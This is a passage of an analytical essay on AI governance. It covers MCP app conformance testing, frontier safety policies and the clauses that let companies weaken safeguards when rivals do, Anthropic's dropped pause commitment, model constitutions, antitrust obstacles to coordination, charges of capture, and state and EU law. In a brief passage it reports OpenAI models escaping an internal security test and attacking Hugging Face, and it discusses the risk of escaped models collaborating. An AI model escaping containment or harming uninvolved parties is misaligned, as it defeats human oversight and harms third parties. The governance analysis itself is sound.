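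The programme may not be the only reason suppliers stayed close to the official code. They would also have had to maintain any changes they made to it, as Brave found with Chromium. But the tests gave customers a simple way to find out which suppliers had diverged from the official code.

The certificate covers compatibility much better than security. A Kubernetes user can write a network policy, for instance to stop other programs from contacting the payroll program. Some networking add-ons don't enforce these policies, and the conformance tests don't check for this, so a certified product may accept a policy that has no effect.

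MCP has less than this so far. Model Context Protocol explains that the maintainers grade the software kits for building MCP programs in tiers, partly by their results in conformance tests. But a developer can use a top-tier kit to build an app that never asks for approval. The foundation also offers a certificate, the MCPA, which covers security, but it tests people's knowledge and doesn't certify the products they build.

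Testing whether an app waits for the user's consent would not be very hard. A tester could connect the app to a dummy server that offers a tool for deleting files, ask the app to delete something, and leave the approval prompt unanswered. If the server receives the call anyway, the app fails. The foundation could then reserve an official mark for apps that pass, and employers could refuse to buy the others, which would give developers an incentive they now lack to include the prompt.

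## Safety policies of AI companies: copying, loosening and the charge of capture

A tester can find out within minutes whether an app waits for its user's approval, but AI companies' promises about the language models behind such apps are much harder to check. The main promises are in frontier safety policies, which cover a company's most capable ("frontier") models. Each policy lists abilities that would make a model dangerous and commits the company to particular safeguards once a model has them.

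If tests show that a new model could help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, a typical policy requires the company to block requests for such help and protect the model's files from theft before releasing the model. The tests don't always give a clear answer. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards while it was still trying to determine whether the model needed them.

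### How the policies spread

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. By October 2025, 13 organisations had such a policy, including Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Shanghai AI Lab, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief for the London research group GovAI.

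The first three policies came to share a basic plan. Each company tests its models for the ability to help with biological or chemical weapons and to automate AI research, sets thresholds for both, and requires stronger protection for models that exceed them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also set thresholds for cyberattacks.

Anthropic counts its rivals' frameworks among the successes of its own policy, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). But governments were also pressing companies to adopt safety policies. Britain asked leading companies to publish theirs before its AI summit in November 2023, and 16 companies promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to write one. Anthropic's policy was the model for the others, but the summits are probably a large part of why they followed so quickly.

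### Copying without a shared text

The later policies derive from Anthropic's, in that rivals borrowed the idea and wrote their own texts. Anthropic wanted this. Its policy page describes good risk governance as "exportable" (Anthropic, 2026), and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes for a "Race to the Top" in which companies adopt each other's safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He gives no figures and is describing his own company's influence, but the mechanism is believable because AI companies compete so hard for staff.

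Copying a safety policy differs from forking software because AI companies have no common upstream policy. When OpenSSL's developers fix a bug, the maintainers of a fork can take the same fix. Each AI company edits only its own policy, and nothing stops working when the policies diverge. In the earlier rule for when a supplier drops a protection, c is zero, so weakening a policy hurts a company only if customers, staff, journalists or governments react against it.

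The companies also measure danger on different scales. Anthropic has AI Safety Levels such as ASL-3, OpenAI rates abilities as High or Critical, and Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels. A model that OpenAI rates High may or may not need ASL-3 safeguards under Anthropic's rules, and no one has published a conversion between the scales.

The right to copy an AI company's safety policy gives the public little protection if the company weakens it. Anyone can keep a copy of Anthropic's old policy, but nobody outside the company can apply it to Claude. OpenSSL's users, by contrast, could carry on with the old version of the library if its steward weakened it. Anthropic does make its changes easy to find by publishing every version and marked-up comparisons with earlier ones. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions up to July 2026, five of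 them from that year.

### Permission to weaken safeguards if a rival does

Anthropic's 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help prevent, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this exception with a much broader one. If a rival passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

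Google DeepMind added its own version in February 2025, when it wrote that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether others adopted them too. OpenAI followed in April. This exception spread from company to company, as the safety policies had, and within about six months all three companies had given themselves permission to respond to a rival's weaker safeguards.

OpenAI attached the most conditions. To loosen its safeguards, it must rigorously confirm that a rival has developed or released a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that loosening them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, remain more protective than the rival, and share information to support that claim. Two companies with this rule couldn't keep loosening their safeguards in response to each other. But if a third company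 had no safeguards, almost any level of protection would be better than that company's, and the main remaining limit would be OpenAI's own judgement of the overall risk.

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon make looser comparisons with what is already available. Meta, for example, treats a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without that model. Williams and colleagues describe what these policies permit but don't report that any company has lowered its safeguards under such a clause.

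The companies argue that one company's safeguards achieve little if an equally dangerous model is available elsewhere without them. Money and time must also matter, though none of the policies lists competition as a reason. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

### When matching a rival raises the risk

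A company that wants to use such a clause honestly has to establish three things:

1. The rival's model really has the dangerous ability.
2. The rival's safeguards really are weaker.
3. Lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk.

Companies can easily get the first two wrong. Anthropic had trouble deciding whether its own Claude Opus 4 had passed a threshold, and it knows far less about other companies' models. Rivals may exaggerate their models' abilities in announcements and keep some of their safeguards secret. A company under commercial pressure is also likely to interpret unclear evidence in whatever way saves it money.

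The third point depends on the kind of harm. Suppose a terrorist group already uses a rival's unprotected model, which gives it a 2% chance of making a biological weapon. If another company removes the safeguards from an equally capable model, the risk stays at 2%. This best case for the companies requires that the group know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. A group that knew only the second company's more famous chatbot would go from almost no chance to 2%, and a group that combined the two models' strengths might have a chance above 2%.

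Accidents are different because they increase with the number of people exposed. Suppose a rival has 10 million users and its chatbot seriously harms one in 10,000 of them a year, or 1,000 people, with bad medical advice. A larger company has 40 million users, and its safeguards keep the rate to one in 100,000, or 400 people. If the larger company lowered its safeguards to the rival's level, it would harm 4,000 people, and the total for both companies would rise from 1,400 to 5,000. The larger company's safeguards are just as useful despite the rival's weaker ones.

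Loss of control is the hardest case for the companies. Williams and colleagues point out that if one risky model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, a second could double that chance. Several escaped models might also work together or exchange code.

Small increases also add up. If ten companies each in turn accept a 5% rise in total risk as too small to matter, total risk ends up about 63% higher. Each company could defend its own decision, and without a regulator nobody would be responsible for the combined increase.

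I think the clauses are broader than the companies' argument justifies. I find the argument convincing only for misuse, and mainly where a rival has published a capable model's weights, so that anyone can download the model and nobody can withdraw it.

### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic also wrote that the system in its early policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. On 24 February 2026, the company released version 3.0 of the policy without this commitment (Anthropic, 2026). Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this version the most significant update so far.

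Anthropic argued that a pause by one company could leave the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that the industry had not reached the agreement about risks that Anthropic had hoped for (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). In a statement to Business Insider, reported in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

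The new policy relies more on disclosure. Anthropic sets safety goals in a public roadmap, publishes regular reports on the risks of its models, and provides for outside reviews of those reports. It also lists safeguards it thinks the whole industry should adopt. Some promises still depend on what competitors do. Time magazine reported in February that Anthropic had committed to match or exceed competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

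Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has largely given up firm barriers to release and will instead decide whether its own arguments are good enough. Disclosure lets outsiders criticise those arguments, but judging whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks is much harder than checking whether the required safeguards are in place, as critics could under the old rule.

Anthropic extends the logic of the competitor clauses from safeguards to development itself, and its argument has the same weakness. A pause would reduce the chance that Anthropic's own models cause a disaster, whatever its rivals do. Anthropic's case therefore depends on the further claim that it does more good by staying at the front, through its research and its influence on other companies. That may be true, but any company in the lead could make the same claim.

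### Protections that became stricter

The companies have tightened some rules too. In September 2025 Google DeepMind removed the line that made its protections depend on other companies, although it kept a weaker passage about the limited value of acting alone. In 2026 Anthropic expanded its safeguards against cyberattacks and changed its usage policy to stop people from using Claude to find new ways of breaking widely used encryption, according to the company's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*.

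Anthropic also met one of its roadmap goals early. It had promised to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for getting past its chemical and biological weapons filters that was at least as good as the combined efforts of hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people for finding such weaknesses. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on 6 October 2026, after a comparison with bounties run between April and September. Anthropic set the goal and also judged the result, but outsiders can at least ask about a dated goal with a stated comparison.

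The biggest change came on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company had given up its commitment to pause nine months earlier. Evidently a company can act cautiously without being required to, but it can also end a voluntary pause whenever it likes.

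The pause applies to general release, while the old commitment applied to training. The difference matters because a model can do damage before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal security test and attacked Hugging Face, an AI model host that was not involved in the test.

### Claude's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec

AI companies also publish documents about how their models should behave. Anthropic calls its document a constitution and uses it to train Claude. In the January 2026 version, the company explains the reasons for most of its guidance, keeps a few absolute prohibitions, and tells Claude to give high priority to not undermining human oversight. OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024. The Model Spec ranks OpenAI's own rules above the instructions of a developer who builds an app on the model, and the developer's instructions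 above the user's.

Unlike the safety policies, these documents come with an explicit right to fork. Both companies released them under CC0, a Creative Commons tool for giving up copyright as far as the law allows. Anyone may change the text and use the result in a competing product without asking permission or giving credit. W3C refused for years to grant such a right for HTML.

Few organisations seem to have made much use of it, and no large AI company appears to have adopted a rival's document as its own. One of the clearest adaptations predates both licences. In early 2024 Hugging Face trained one version of an open model on principles from Anthropic's earlier constitution, and another on principles written to imitate the style of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. This was fairly easy because the training method has a model criticise and rewrite its own answers according to whatever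 principles the developers supply.

A company making a fork of this kind could remove a protection in minutes, for example by deleting the passages on human oversight. An exact copy doesn't guarantee protection either, because two companies could train different models on the same constitution and get different behaviour. A customer would have to test the models to find out whether they followed it. Even Anthropic applies the constitution only to its general-access models and may train specialised ones differently.

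### The calls for common rules in September 2026

In September 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued that separate promises were no longer enough. OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules on testing, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress in AI capabilities. He gave two reasons. AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, which could outrun people's ability to control it, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a badly aligned group of agents might do. He proposed three steps:

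- **Embedded evaluators:** each company gives outside specialists, such as the evaluation group METR, the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
- **Democratic coordination:** companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- **Global coordination:** democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

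Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others and had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to have outsiders confirm it, but he didn't propose to stop training.

OpenAI published its own plan on 21 September in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. The company wanted the United States to lead the development of international standards, with a common way to measure and report incidents. Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*, reports that safety institutes around the world would help set the standards through a centre in the US Commerce Department. OpenAI wanted the standards to cover incidents during testing as well as after release.

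### Why companies can copy each other but may not agree

Amodei acknowledged that some of this coordination would be legally difficult. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms.

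If two companies agreed to hold back their next models for six months because both had failed a safety test, a court could see competitors restricting output, much like two factories that agree to produce less, even if the companies had an excellent reason. Felstead thinks the outcome would depend on the details of the agreement. The uncertainty may deter companies, and he suggests it as one possible reason OpenAI and Anthropic limited a 2025 joint testing exercise to models they had already released.

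Collusion under antitrust law requires an agreement, so a company that copies a rival's safety policy on its own initiative runs little legal risk. This is an advantage of standards that anyone may copy. But a company can also lower its safeguards in response to a rival without any agreement, and a promise between rivals to stop doing so would be legally risky.

Felstead proposes several remedies. Congress could amend a law that protects joint research so that it covers temporary pauses tied to specific dangers; the law currently excludes agreements to restrict output. Congress could also create an exemption for sharing safety information, like the one it passed for cybersecurity in 2015. The antitrust agencies could issue new guidelines to replace those they withdrew in December 2024, or companies could ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance.

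*AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a bill that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced in July 2026 to let AI companies share information about threats. Amodei asked for government mediation or "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". A right to share information probably wouldn't be enough for a joint pause, because the companies would also need permission to restrict output.

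### The charge of capture

The strongest attack came from Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere. In *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, which Cohere published the day after Amodei's essay, he called the plan a cartel. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but objects to a few dominant Silicon Valley companies writing them and deciding how fast the technology should advance.

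Gomez compares the proposal with the history of credit ratings. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave three rating firms official status without publishing criteria for how others could earn it. The companies whose bonds were rated paid the rating firms. Twenty-five years later there were still only three official firms, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis of 2008. Gomez also cites a European antitrust exemption of 1985. Carmakers had sought it, arguing that they needed to control who sold and repaired their vehicles because the vehicles were complex and safety-critical.

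The rating firms are a useful warning about embedded evaluators, because an evaluator that depends on a company for access or money has reason to be lenient. The FSC's auditors, whom forest managers choose and pay, differed widely in how many violations they reported. But Amodei named METR only as an example and didn't ask for a closed list of evaluators. The comparison with the rating firms would be much closer if lawmakers gave official status to a few evaluators without specifying how others could qualify.

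In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, a critic of technology companies, agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that bank supervisors, Amodei's precedent for embedded evaluators, are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can't fine anyone. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, object to the antitrust request itself, calling it "a ruse".

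Gomez has an interest too, since Cohere competes with these companies and would have to follow their rules. Amodei's and OpenAI's requests for binding laws make it harder to argue that they only want to police themselves. In his November essay, Amodei proposed legislation on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, the pace of progress, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Such laws would address much of Karpf's objection, because regulators could enforce them, but not necessarily Gomez's, because large companies can often afford compliance more easily than small ones.

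The freedom to write a rival policy is a good defence against capture as long as the policies are voluntary. Cohere already has its own policy, and Anthropic can't stop it from writing another. That freedom would offer much less protection if governments or large customers required a standard written by Cohere's biggest competitors. Mills reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are planning a standards body, which may launch by early 2027, and that critics fear it will exclude smaller companies and developers of open models. Who is allowed to vote in that body, and whether Congress or regulators adopt its standards, will probably matter more than what its founders wrote in September.

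For now, the White House has chosen self-regulation. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with President Trump, who called it "morally binding". The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei described it as only a start.

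### What the law already requires

Two American states have turned parts of the voluntary policies into legal duties. The main requirements of California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Violations carry fines of up to $1 million each. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours. California's revenue threshold partly addresses the fear that safety rules will crush small competitors.

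SB 53 regulates honesty more strictly than safety. Each developer chooses its own danger thresholds and safeguards, and may weaken them if it publishes the new version with its reasons within 30 days. Weaker commitments are also easier to comply with. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document, so the law probably wouldn't have stopped it from dropping its commitment to pause.

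The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice gives them a recognised way to comply. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and Mills reports that the European Commission had sent questions to more than 30 AI companies by 1 September. The code seems to let a company compare its model with openly available ones when deciding how well to protect it from theft. Williams and colleagues found it less clear whether a company may use a rival's weakness to justify weaker safeguards against harmful behaviour. If regulators decide that it may not, the competitor clauses will have much less effect in Europe.

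The White House accord of September is voluntary and adds no legal duty (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A company that signed it and then skipped the outside evaluation would break its word but face no penalty under the accord. Basu notes that the accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", which leaves room for tougher federal rules.
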